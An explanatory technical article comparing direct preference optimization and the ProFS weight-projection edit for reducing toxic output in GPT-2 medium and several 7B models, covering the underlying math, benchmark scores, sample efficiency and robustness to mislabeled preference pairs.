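# Do Weight Projection and Preference Tuning Reduce Toxicity by the Same Mechanism?

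## What the two methods change, and what "the same mechanism" could mean

Language models learn to write by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in large collections of web text. Some of that text is abusive, so the models also learn to produce insults, slurs and obscenities, sometimes after harmless prompts. Two of the methods for reducing such output use pairs of texts, one toxic and one non-toxic, to change the model's weights. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to assign relatively more probability to the non-toxic text in each pair. Projection computes a few "toxic directions" from the pairs and removes them from the weights, without any training.

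In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) proposed a projection method called ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces) and described it as a denoised version of a single DPO step. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared a model before and after DPO and found its toxic weights almost unchanged. If the two methods are nearly the same operation, it seems odd that ProFS deletes what DPO leaves in place. Some of this tension may be real, but some comes from the word "mechanism", which can refer to at least five different things.

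### Neurons and the vectors they add

Both papers mostly use GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters, which is small by present standards. Like every transformer, it keeps a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream, which in this model has 1,024 entries. Each of the 24 layers adds to the stream, first through attention, which moves information between positions, and then through an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which handles each position separately. After the last layer, the model compares the stream with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary and gives higher probability to tokens whose vectors match more closely.

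An MLP layer in GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons, each with two weight vectors. The key vector $\mathbf{k}_i$ determines how strongly the neuron fires, and the value vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ is what the neuron then adds to the stream. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, wrote the output of the whole layer as a weighted sum (leaving out bias terms):

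$$\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i} m_i \mathbf{v}_i, \qquad m_i = f(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer, $m_i$ is the neuron's activation, and $f$ is a fixed function. GPT-2 uses GELU, which returns roughly its input when the input is large and positive, and a small negative number when the input is mildly negative. A neuron that seems to be off may therefore still add a small negative multiple of its value vector, and these contributions can add up across thousands of neurons.

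Given this sum, a method can keep a toxic vector out of the stream either by altering $\mathbf{v}_i$ or by making $m_i$ small. Making $m_i$ small requires changing either the key or the stream that arrives from the layers below. Much of the disagreement about DPO and projection is over which of these changes occurs.

But how does anyone know that a vector of 1,024 numbers is toxic? Geva and colleagues took the dot product of the value vector with the stored vector $\mathbf{e}_t$ of every token $t$ and sorted the results. The rule behind the list is that adding $m_i\mathbf{v}_i$ to the stream multiplies the unnormalized probability of token $t$ by

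$$\exp(m_i \, \mathbf{e}_t\cdot\mathbf{v}_i)$$

The product $\mathbf{e}_t\cdot\mathbf{v}_i$ is fixed after training, so only the activation $m_i$ varies with the input. If the product is 2, an activation of 1.5 increases the token's weight about twentyfold, and an activation of −0.1 shrinks it by about a fifth. One value vector in GPT-2 has "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" among its top tokens. In GPT-2 medium, Lee and colleagues found that neuron 770 in layer 19 promotes obscenities along with "garbage" and "trash", while neuron 771 in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Neurons like these, whose value vectors point strongly along a toxic direction, are called toxic neurons.

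These lists deserve some caution. When Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for patterns in the top 30 tokens of sampled vectors from the smallest GPT-2, the students could tie only 37% of the tokens to any concept, against 16% for random vectors. They argue that the task is hard for people and that the true share is higher, but acknowledge that value vectors may combine into meanings that none of them has alone. The lists also capture only a vector's direct effect on the output, not what later layers do with it. Still, they are good enough to guide interventions. Geva and colleagues picked ten value vectors whose top tokens were words like "safe" and "thank" and fixed their activations at 3. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, with a modest loss of fluency. When they instead chose ten vectors with an automatic toxicity grader, the share fell only to 52.7%.

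### What DPO optimizes and what a projection deletes

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that older procedure, developers fit a reward model to people's judgments and then train the language model to earn high reward without drifting far from its starting point, with the drift measured as KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The best trade-off between reward and drift has a known formula, and solving it for the reward gives

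$$r(c,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

for a text $y$ that follows a prompt $c$. The term $Z(c)$ is very expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone. Under the usual model of preferences, the chance that people prefer one text to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so $Z(c)$ cancels. With the non-toxic text as the preferred one, the loss is

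$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{non}}\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{non}}\mid c)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{tox}}\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{tox}}\mid c)}\right)\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. $\pi_\theta(y\mid c)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole text $y$ after the prompt $c$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid c)$ is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. Each fraction measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of one text. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps the difference between the two to a number from 0 to 1, and the loss is low when that number is close to 1.

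The constant $\beta$ sets how much a given departure from the reference model counts. Lee and colleagues used 0.1. Suppose training has made the non-toxic text 148 times more probable and the toxic text 148 times less probable. The logarithms of these changes are 5 and −5, so their difference is 10, which $\beta$ scales down to 1. The loss for that pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31, and training can still lower it substantially by moving further from the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the same departure would leave a loss below 0.01, so a smaller $\beta$ permits larger departures. Because only the difference counts, the loss can also fall while both texts become less probable, as long as the toxic one drops by a larger factor.

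The gradient, which gives the direction of each training step, pushes the probability of the non-toxic text up and that of the toxic text down. It gives more weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. At the first step the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a weight of one half. The first step is therefore far simpler to analyse than the rest of training, and the comparison with ProFS strictly applies only to that step.

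According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the loss limits drift implicitly, through the reference model. No term penalizes changes to the weights themselves. The loss depends on the probabilities of whole texts and not on anything inside the network, so many different weight changes could lower it equally well. Only experiments can show which of them training produces.

A projection method computes a few toxic directions from the pairs and builds a matrix $P$ that extracts the part of any vector lying along them. It then replaces every value vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ in the chosen layers with $\mathbf{v}_i - P\mathbf{v}_i$, so no neuron in those layers can write along a toxic direction.

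DPO can change any parameter in GPT-2, including keys, values, attention weights and token embeddings. ProFS edits only the value vectors in the upper layers, so attention and the unedited lower layers can still add a toxic component to the residual stream.

### The shared test bed

Lee and colleagues built the training pairs, and Uppaal and colleagues reused them, so comparisons between the two methods rest on the same data. The prompts are sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For the non-toxic member of each pair, GPT-2 continued the prompt with its most probable tokens. For the toxic member, Lee and colleagues used PPLM, a technique from *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019). During generation, PPLM uses the gradients of a small classifier on top of the language model to push the model's hidden state towards text with a wanted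 attribute, without changing the model's weights. Here the attribute was toxicity, and the classifier was a linear probe, a single direction in the last layer's residual stream that Lee and colleagues had fitted to 561,808 labelled online comments. This produced 24,576 pairs.

The text labeled toxic in a pair is not always toxic. In one pair that Uppaal and colleagues print, it only reports that netball associations have withdrawn from a competition. A second weakness may matter more for the question of mechanism. GPT-2 generated the toxic texts while its residual stream was being pushed along a linear direction. Such texts could well make toxicity look more like a matter of one or a few directions than abuse written by people would, and that would favor projection.

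Both groups test a model by having it continue prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gehman and colleagues sampled the openings so that mild and severe toxicity both occur often. They also identified 1,225 prompts after which each of five language models, including GPT-2, produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. The later papers use a "challenge" set of 1,199 such prompts. Many are toxic themselves, while others are innocent openings such as "full of", where the most likely next word happens to be rude. Scores on this set measure behaviour under strong provocation and are weak evidence of how often a model is toxic in ordinary use.

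Lee and colleagues graded the continuations with Perspective, a commercial classifier whose score estimates the probability that a comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. Its ratings matched Gehman and colleagues' own judgments on 88% of web documents but only 80% of texts by GPT-2. Such classifiers also rely heavily on swear words and give inflated scores to text that mentions minority identities or is in African American English. A method that mainly removes obscenities may therefore look better than one that mainly removes contempt. Researchers can check the published Perspective scores only until December 31, 2026, which Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service.

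Uppaal and colleagues used Detoxify, a set of open models from the company Unitary. The model page for Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta* lists several versions, which differ in architecture and in the comment-classification challenge that supplied their training data. Detoxify scores are not interchangeable with those from the scorer Lee and colleagues used. For untouched GPT-2 medium on the same prompts, Lee and colleagues report a toxicity of 0.453, and Uppaal and colleagues report 48.00%. These scores are close, but the two scorers' results may differ more once a method has changed the kind of text the model writes.

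Both papers check for damage to the model by measuring perplexity on WikiText-2, which shows how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 22 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, about the same as in a choice among 22 equally likely tokens. The baselines differ here too, at 21.7 for Lee and colleagues and 29.70 for Uppaal and colleagues, so only changes within one paper are meaningful. Perplexity can detect when a model has lost basic grammar, but it is less reliable for detecting subtler harm, especially because the training prompts also come from WikiText-2. A model could predict encyclopedic prose as well as before and still get worse at conversation.

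### Five senses of "the same mechanism"

Someone who claims that two methods reduce toxicity in the same way could mean any of the following.

| Sense | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Same information | Both methods rely on the same features of the pairs, so a given flaw in the data harms both or neither. |
| Same direction of weight change | The difference between new and old weights points the same way, whatever its size. |
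| Same change in activations | On the same prompts the same neurons fire less or more, and the residual stream shifts alike. |
| Same outputs | The two models give similar probabilities to the same tokens or, more loosely, reach similar toxicity at similar perplexity. |
| Same response to later disturbance | A given later change, such as rescaled weights or further training, brings toxicity back in both models or in neither. |

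All of these are matters of degree, and agreement in one sense implies agreement in another less often than one might expect. Identical weights would guarantee agreement in the last three senses, since weights and input together determine everything the model computes. A shared *direction* of weight change implies very little, because the changes can still differ greatly in size. A projection changes each value vector by exactly $-P\mathbf{v}_i$, which removes its toxic component. A training step could move the vectors in the same direction but only a thousandth as far, leaving every toxic neuron intact.

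A method can also change a layer's weights without changing its activations. In the lowest layer that a projection edits, the keys and the incoming stream are unchanged, so every neuron fires as before and only what it writes is different. Activations can shift only in the layers above, as a side effect. DPO can change activations directly, in any layer.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows that outputs can mislead about mechanism, because two different interventions gave similar average toxicity and perplexity. Besides testing the DPO model, they left GPT-2's weights unchanged and subtracted a multiple of the probe's toxic direction from the last layer's residual stream during generation. The subtraction reduced toxicity from 0.453 to 0.245, while DPO reduced it to 0.208. Perplexity was 23.56 with the subtraction and 23.34 with DPO, but they had chosen the multiple to produce this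 match.

Internally, the two methods have little in common. The subtraction changes no weights, whereas DPO changes all of them very slightly. The subtraction leaves every neuron below the last layer firing as before, whereas DPO leaves the toxic neurons in place but makes them fire less. The probe's direction came from labelled comments and DPO's training signal came from the pairs, but the two sources are related because the probe had steered the writing of the toxic texts. The methods also fail differently. Removing the subtraction restores GPT-2 exactly. DPO can't be removed this way, but when Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, the DPO model's toxicity rose back to 0.458. They did not try the same rescaling on the model with the subtraction, so we don't know how the two compare under that change.

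The two claims about DPO and ProFS also concern different rows of the table, so they could both be right. When Uppaal and colleagues call the projection a denoised DPO step, they are referring to the information in the pairs and the direction in which it would move the weights. Lee and colleagues measured how far the weights had moved by the end of training and what happened to the activations.

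## ProFS and DPO trained on the same pairs: how the edit works and how the two score

To find its toxic directions, ProFS runs the unedited model on both texts of each pair, records the residual stream at the end of each text, and looks for the few directions along which the toxic and non-toxic records differ most. The remaining steps use only linear algebra. With 500 pairs and GPT-2 medium, Uppaal and colleagues needed about 16 seconds for the edit and 187 seconds for DPO on the same type of graphics card.

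### From pairs to edited weights

The method handles each layer separately. As Uppaal and colleagues explain on their project page, it represents a text by the residual stream at the text's last token. By then attention has carried information from earlier tokens to that position, so one vector can stand in for the whole text, although the last word also leaves its own mark. Let $\mathbf{x}_i^{\text{tox}}$ and $\mathbf{x}_i^{\text{non}}$ be these vectors for the two members of pair $i$. Stacking the vectors of all $N$ pairs as rows and subtracting gives the difference matrix:

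$$T^0 = X^{\text{tox}} - X^{\text{non}}$$

These differences contain more than toxicity. The average of the non-toxic vectors, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, mostly promotes commas, "and", "the" and other very frequent tokens, and texts contain different amounts of it, so it does not cancel in the subtraction. A model that lost this direction would struggle to form sentences. ProFS therefore removes it from the differences before looking for toxic directions, a step called centering:

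$$T = T^0\left(I - \frac{\boldsymbol{\mu}\boldsymbol{\mu}^\top}{\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2}\right)$$

The published algorithm uses the non-toxic mean for $\boldsymbol{\mu}$. The project page instead describes $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ as the mean of the differences, which looks like a slip. Removing that direction would delete the shift that the toxic texts have in common, which the method is meant to find.

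Next comes the SVD, $T = U\Sigma V^\top$. The first column of $V$, $\mathbf{v}_1$, is the unit vector along which the rows of $T$ are largest, measured by the sum of their squared components. The second column is the best such direction at right angles to the first, and so on. ProFS keeps the first $k$ columns as the toxic subspace and projects the value vectors away from it:

$$P = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{v}_j\mathbf{v}_j^\top, \qquad W^{\text{edited}} = (I-P)\,W$$

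Here $W$ is the matrix whose columns are the layer's value vectors. The edit happens once, and the model then runs at the same speed as before.

### An example with three pairs

Suppose the residual stream had only three entries, for the frequent-word direction, toxicity and context (what the text is about). Three pairs give these differences:

$$(0.5,\ 2,\ 0.1),\qquad (-0.3,\ 3,\ -0.1),\qquad (0.2,\ 2,\ 0)$$

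Centering sets the first entry of each to zero. The squared toxic entries then add up to $4+9+4=17$ and the squared context entries to only 0.02, so the top direction, about $(0, 1, -0.006)$, points almost exactly along toxicity. It tilts slightly towards context because the most toxic pair also happens to have a negative context entry.

With $k=1$, the value vector $(0.4, 0.9, 0.3)$ has a dot product of about 0.898 with the top direction. Subtracting 0.898 times that direction leaves $(0.4, 0.002, 0.305)$, which almost eliminates the toxic entry and barely changes the others. A value vector that pushes against toxicity, such as $(0.4, -0.9, 0.3)$, loses just as much of its toxic entry. Because the projection removes the component along the direction whatever its sign, an edit isn't guaranteed to make a model less toxic.

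Centering would hardly matter in this example because the first entries are small. If they were ten times larger (5, −3 and 2), the top direction without centering would be about $(0.98, 0.22, 0.02)$, which mostly represents frequent words. With $k=1$, the edit would leave most of the toxicity. With $k=2$, it would remove both toxicity and frequent words, turning the value vector into roughly $(0, 0, 0.3)$.

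Something like the last case happens in GPT-2 medium. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped the centering, toxicity fell to 9.91%, far lower than with any other version of the edit, but perplexity rose from 29.70 to 94.89. The model continued "Bloody" with "Sunday" and then fragments that resemble computer code. Nonsense can get a low toxicity score, so toxicity scores mean little without a measure of fluency.

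### Why the top directions should be toxic

To justify the method, Uppaal and colleagues use a factor model, which treats each observed vector as a sum of a few hidden components plus noise:

$$\mathbf{x}_i^{\text{tox}} = a_i^{\text{tox}}\boldsymbol{\mu} + B\mathbf{f}_i + \tilde{B}\tilde{\mathbf{f}}_i + \mathbf{u}_i^{\text{tox}}$$

$$\mathbf{x}_i^{\text{non}} = a_i^{\text{non}}\boldsymbol{\mu} + \tilde{B}\tilde{\mathbf{f}}_i + \mathbf{u}_i^{\text{non}}$$

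The columns of $B$ are the true toxic directions, and $\mathbf{f}_i$ contains the amount of each in text $i$. $\tilde{B}$ and $\tilde{\mathbf{f}}_i$ are the equivalents for context, and the $\mathbf{u}$ terms are noise. Both texts in a pair have the same context term, so it cancels in the difference, and centering removes the $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ term. Each row of $T$ is then a toxic part, $B^*\mathbf{f}_i$, plus leftover noise, where $B^*$ is $B$ without any component along $\boldsymbol{\mu}$. Without noise, the top $k$ directions of the SVD would span the toxic subspace exactly.

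With noise, the estimate is off by a limited amount. If $F$ holds the $\mathbf{f}_i$ as rows and $G$ the noise, then

$$\|P - P_{B^*}\| \le \frac{C_k\,\|G\|}{\sigma_k\!\left(F(B^*)^\top\right)}$$

The left side measures how far the estimated subspace is from the true one. It is 0 when they coincide and 1 when some direction in one is perpendicular to all of the other. The bound on the right is a constant times the strength of the noise, divided by the strength of the weakest toxic direction. A weak toxic direction is therefore easy to miss, even when others are strong enough to find.

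For a single toxic direction and independent noise in every entry, the bound shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N} + 1/\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of entries in the residual stream. GPT-2 medium has $D=1{,}024$, so the bound is roughly an unknown constant times 0.48 for 5 pairs, 0.17 for 50 and 0.08 for 500. Most of the gain should therefore come from the first few dozen pairs. Consistent with this, the subspaces that Uppaal and colleagues computed from 50 pairs agreed closely with those from a separate run on 500.

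The assumption that paired texts share a context is doubtful, because they share a prompt and then diverge. In one printed pair about a television series, the non-toxic text recounts a trip to a family farm, while the supposedly toxic text recommends an episode. The directions also suggest that context does not fully cancel. In layer 14, the first direction promotes obscenities and the second promotes "damn", "really", "kinda" and "stupid", but the third promotes "disclaimer" and "Opinion" and the fourth "nation" and "globalization". If context had cancelled completely, the third and fourth directions should look like noise, not recognizable topics. ProFS seems to work because toxic differences are larger than differences in context, which makes the choice of $k$ important.

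Under the model, any consistent difference between the two sets of texts also counts as toxicity. But the sets differ in more than toxicity. For the toxic texts, the settings of Lee and colleagues allowed a choice among ten candidate tokens at each step, not just the most probable one. "Really" and "kinda" in the second direction may partly reflect a more casual style. The error bound does not cover this problem, because it concerns random noise and a stylistic difference would count as signal.

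### How many directions, and in which layers

A common way to choose $k$ is to plot the singular values (the strengths of the directions) and find where the curve flattens. That is subjective, so Uppaal and colleagues used ScreeNot, a statistical procedure that estimates how many directions give the best approximation of a noisy matrix. They gave it 50 pairs and an upper limit of 10, and it mostly returned 2 or 3 and occasionally 4 or 5. Because ScreeNot minimizes approximation error and does not measure toxicity, they used its estimates only to narrow the range, then chose $k$ by cross-validation, which compares candidate values on held-out data. They selected $k=2$ for GPT-2 medium and $k=10$ for the larger models, which was also ScreeNot's upper limit.

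Using the same $k$ for every layer is a compromise. In layer 16 of GPT-2 medium, the third direction still promotes words about sex and sexual violence, but the edit does not remove it when $k=2$.

The other setting is the first layer to edit. The description of the experiments gives layer 11 for GPT-2 medium, but the appendix gives layers 15 to 24, and the scores for exactly those layers match the headline result. The two descriptions disagree for the larger models as well, so anyone repeating the work should check the starting layer first. The choice has a large effect:

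| Layers edited in GPT-2 medium | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.00 | 29.70 |
| 1–24 | 49.80 | 46.25 |
| 1–10 | 74.63 | 38.41 |
| 5–15 | 44.81 | 30.06 |
| 10–20 | 32.04 | 30.37 |
| 15–24 | 26.83 | 32.50 |

Uppaal and colleagues explain the pattern by citing earlier findings that low layers process shallow features of the text and high layers process its meaning. That fits the worse perplexity when the edit includes the lowest layers. It does not obviously explain why editing layers 1 to 10 made the model more toxic. The projection may have removed contributions that had been reducing toxicity, but nobody has tested this.

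### The published scores

For the main comparison, Uppaal and colleagues gave ProFS 500 pairs and DPO 2,000. They ran DPO with Lee and colleagues' code and default settings and stopped when the loss on validation pairs no longer improved. On the larger models they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. Mistral-SFT in the table is Mistral 7B after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses. All scores are averages over three random samples of pairs.

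| Model | Toxicity (%): untouched | DPO | ProFS | Perplexity: untouched | DPO | ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 48.00 | 36.36 | 26.83 | 29.70 | 29.86 | 32.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.45 | 36.42 | 30.40 | 7.49 | 7.52 | 7.99 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 33.45 | 23.96 | 26.03 | 8.22 | 8.38 | 8.83 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.47 | 45.31 | 43.49 | 14.67 | 14.37 | 13.83 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.31 | 43.67 | 37.36 | 13.24 | 13.96 | 14.53 |

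ProFS gives lower toxicity than DPO in four of the five models, all except Mistral-SFT. The gap is largest on GPT-2 medium, the smallest model. Neither method reduces toxicity much on OPT. ProFS also gives higher perplexity than DPO on every model except OPT, where both methods lower perplexity.

On the project page, Uppaal and colleagues call the two methods "on par" and take the similarity as a hint of a shared mechanism. The table supports this only weakly, because on GPT-2 medium the methods end up almost ten points apart in toxicity and also differ in perplexity.

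Perplexity on Wikipedia text may exaggerate the difference in how much the two methods degrade the model. Uppaal and colleagues also used GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 medium, to measure the fluency of the continuations. Their perplexity was 18.51 for the original model, 18.97 after DPO and 19.03 after ProFS. By this measure, the two methods degrade the model about equally, at least on prompts that provoke toxicity.

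Seven standard tests also measured the larger models' reading, common sense and science knowledge. Average scores changed by about a point or less. For Mistral 7B, the printed averages are 65.32 after DPO and 63.59 after ProFS, but the individual test scores average 64.55 and 63.18. The unedited model averages 64.23, so ProFS lowers the average by about one point, not the 0.6 implied by the printed figure. The largest drop is on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, where the score falls from 73.95 to 70.96.

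Uppaal and colleagues compared ProFS and DPO outside toxicity only once, using HH-Golden, a set of preference pairs for a helpful and harmless assistant in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses. They applied each method to Mistral 7B with 500 pairs and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, compare each resulting model's responses with the original model's. ProFS won 78.2% of its comparisons and DPO won 74.1%. They reported no error bar for the four-point gap.

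The judge agreed with the labels of the training pairs 93.2% of the time. But GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses in those pairs, so a judge from the same family may have been recognizing a familiar style. One printed example also casts some doubt on the judge's verdicts. When asked how to set up a phishing site, the edited Mistral replied in part, "You can't, but you can certainly try, and you'll probably succeed". The judge preferred this to the original model's answer, which said that it could not be done and explained website encryption.

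### Is ProFS really more sample-efficient?

Uppaal and colleagues claim that DPO needs "orders of magnitude more data" to match ProFS. They base this on runs with different numbers of pairs on GPT-2 medium:

| Pairs | DPO toxicity (%) | ProFS toxicity (%) | DPO perplexity | ProFS perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47.85 | 40.68 | 29.71 | 31.19 |
| 50 | 47.38 | 30.64 | 29.75 | 31.37 |
| 100 | 46.12 | 28.62 | 29.69 | 32.37 |
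| 500 | 37.61 | 26.83 | 29.78 | 32.50 |
| 1,000 | 37.61 | 26.62 | 29.78 | 32.26 |

With 50 pairs, ProFS beats DPO trained on 50 pairs and even DPO trained on 2,000 (36.36%), which is 40 times as much data. The project page claims only that ProFS needs about four times less data, the ratio of 2,000 pairs to 500.

The 5-pair result is much less reliable. The standard deviation across the three runs was 4.07 points, and with 10 pairs the average was slightly worse, at 42.57%. The edit had also already caused more than half of its eventual increase in perplexity. Choosing $k$ took 50 pairs for ScreeNot and then a round of cross-validation, so an edit "with 5 pairs" relies on information from more than 5 pairs.

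The larger problem is the DPO baseline, because other results on the same model suggest that DPO can reduce toxicity further. In Uppaal and colleagues' experiment, toxicity fell by 24% with DPO and 44% with ProFS, and increasing the DPO training set from 500 to 2,000 pairs lowered toxicity by little more than a point. When Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium with DPO until the validation loss converged, after about 6,000 pairs, toxicity fell by 54%. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, used the full set of 24,576 pairs and report a fall of 61%, measured with Detoxify.

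The two larger reductions may not be independent. Lee is a co-author on the paper by Yang and colleagues, and their tuned GPT-2 has the same reported perplexity as the earlier one, so it may be the same model. Even so, one well-trained DPO model would be enough to show that DPO can reduce toxicity much further than the baseline in the ProFS comparison does.

With only 500 pairs, DPO may have taken too few training steps to change the model much. The default settings of Lee and colleagues use four pairs per step and a very low learning rate, $10^{-6}$. One pass through 6,000 pairs therefore takes about 1,500 steps, while one pass through 500 takes only 125. Uppaal and colleagues report the number of pairs but not the number of steps, so it is hard to tell whether DPO lacked information or its weights had not moved far enough. If steps were the limit, a higher learning rate or more passes over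 the same 500 pairs could improve DPO and shrink ProFS's advantage.

Perplexity also changes the comparison. ProFS raised perplexity on GPT-2 medium by 9.4%, the DPO baseline by 0.5%, and the DPO model of Lee and colleagues by 7.6%. So a DPO model that raised perplexity nearly as much as ProFS also removed a larger share of the toxicity. With ProFS, toxicity levels off at about 26.6% however many pairs are used. If the larger DPO reductions carried over to Uppaal and colleagues' scoring, toxicity with DPO would be between 18% and 22%.

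That estimate is rough because papers can report different scores even for the same model. Yang and colleagues and Uppaal and colleagues both used Detoxify to score unmodified GPT-2 medium on the challenge prompts, but one group reports 54.5% and the other 48.0%. The groups may have scored continuations of different lengths, and a longer text is more likely to contain an insult. They may also have used different versions of Detoxify or different decoding methods.

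ProFS may still reduce toxicity more than DPO if slightly higher perplexity is acceptable. Editing layers 10 to 20 instead of 15 to 24 gives a toxicity of 32.04%, four points below the DPO baseline, and a perplexity of 30.37, half a point above it. The evidence therefore supports the claim that ProFS reduces toxicity more with a few dozen pairs than DPO does with its default settings. It does not show that ProFS can replace DPO when thousands of pairs are available.

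Later work has not settled the matter. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), which proposes another projection method, again trains its DPO baseline on 2,000 pairs with default settings but tunes three settings of ProFS for each model.

A better comparison would train DPO on all 24,576 pairs, try several learning rates, and save the model at regular intervals. This would give a curve of toxicity against perplexity instead of a single point. We could get a similar curve for ProFS by varying $k$ and the layers edited, and by removing only a fraction $\lambda$ of the toxic component, using $I-\lambda P$ instead of $I-P$. We could then compare the two methods' toxicity at the same perplexity.

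A fair comparison would have every model continue the same prompts with the same decoding settings and length, and would grade the outputs with the same version of one scorer. It should measure perplexity on ordinary conversation as well as on Wikipedia. To test sample efficiency, it would repeat these measurements for each number of pairs, train DPO until more steps stop helping, and include the pairs used for tuning in each method's total. Mistral 7B should be included because more DPO raises its perplexity substantially. In the full-data run of Yang and colleagues, DPO cut Mistral's toxicity by 62% but raised its perplexity by 28%, while ProFS, in the table above, cut toxicity by 28% and raised perplexity by 7%.

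## Mislabeled pairs: why the projection tolerates them and DPO does not

Preference data usually contain errors. An annotator who misreads a pair, or has to choose between two texts that are about equally bad, may label the more toxic one non-toxic. To measure the effect of such errors, Uppaal and colleagues swapped the labels in a growing share of 500 pairs and applied both methods to GPT-2 medium. The unmodified model's toxicity is 48.00%.

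| Labels swapped (%) | DPO toxicity (%) | ProFS toxicity (%) | DPO perplexity | ProFS perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.61 | 26.83 | 29.78 | 32.50 |
| 10 | 42.08 | 26.50 | 29.58 | 32.19 |
| 20 | 44.61 | 26.71 | 29.70 | 32.14 |
| 30 | 45.84 | 26.81 | 29.73 | 32.06 |
| 40 | 47.98 | 27.31 | 29.84 | 31.97 |
| 50 | 51.40 | 28.15 | 29.95 | 31.96 |

With 10% of the labels swapped, DPO loses more than 40% of its benefit. With 40% swapped, it has no effect on toxicity, and with 50% swapped, it leaves the model more toxic than before. Toxicity with ProFS rises by 1.3 points from the first row to the last, which is less than the standard deviation of 1.48 points across the three runs with 50% swapped.

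The label errors in this experiment may not be typical of those in practice. The swaps are random, so they mislabel the clearest pairs as often as the borderline ones. Human annotators probably make more mistakes on borderline pairs, whose texts differ less in toxicity and so push DPO less strongly in the wrong direction. DPO also starts from the same weak baseline as in the earlier comparison.

### Why a swapped label leaves the toxic directions in place

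ProFS finds its directions in the difference matrix $T$, whose rows $\mathbf{t}_i$ are the centered differences between toxic and non-toxic texts. These directions are the eigenvectors of the following matrix, meaning the directions that it stretches without turning:

$$T^\top T = \sum_i \mathbf{t}_i\mathbf{t}_i^\top$$

Swapping the labels of a pair turns $\mathbf{t}_i$ into $-\mathbf{t}_i$. Since $(-\mathbf{t}_i)(-\mathbf{t}_i)^\top = \mathbf{t}_i\mathbf{t}_i^\top$, the sum $\sum_i \mathbf{t}_i\mathbf{t}_i^\top$ stays the same however many pairs are mislabeled. In the factorization $T = U\Sigma V^\top$, the swap changes only signs in $U$, which the edit does not use.

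In the earlier example with three pairs, the centered differences were $(0, 2, 0.1)$, $(0, 3, -0.1)$ and $(0, 2, 0)$, with toxicity in the second entry and context in the third. If the second pair has the wrong label, its difference becomes $(0, -3, 0.1)$. The squared toxicity entries still add up to 17, the squared context entries to 0.02, and the products of the two entries to −0.1. These sums determine the SVD directions, so the top direction is still about $(0, 1, -0.006)$.

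One wrong label lowers the toxic entry of the plain average of the differences from 2.33 to 0.33. DPO does not center the differences, and without centering the average also has a frequent-word entry, which rises from 0.13 to 0.33. The average then points as much towards frequent words as towards toxicity. The DPO gradient is more complicated than this average, but it also adds up the pairs with their signs.

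### How much of a DPO step survives

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, worked out what a swap does to DPO in log-linear models, where the logarithm of a text's probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a normalizing term. Let $\mathbf{d}$ be the features of the non-toxic text minus those of the toxic one. Let $z$ be the number inside the logistic function in the DPO loss, which grows as the model learns to favor the non-toxic text. Each pair then pushes the weights by

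$$+\beta\,(1-\sigma(z))\,\mathbf{d}\ \text{ if the label is right},\qquad -\beta\,\sigma(z)\,\mathbf{d}\ \text{ if it is wrong.}$$

If each label is wrong with probability $p$, the expected push is

$$\beta\,(1-p-\sigma(z))\,\mathbf{d}$$

At the first step the model equals its reference, so $z=0$ and $\sigma(z)=\tfrac12$. The gradient is then $(1-2p)$ times what it would be with clean labels. It is zero when half the labels are wrong and reverses direction when more than half are. This factor also holds at the first step for real networks, which are not log-linear, because swapping a pair's labels at $z=0$ reverses the sign of any model's gradient.

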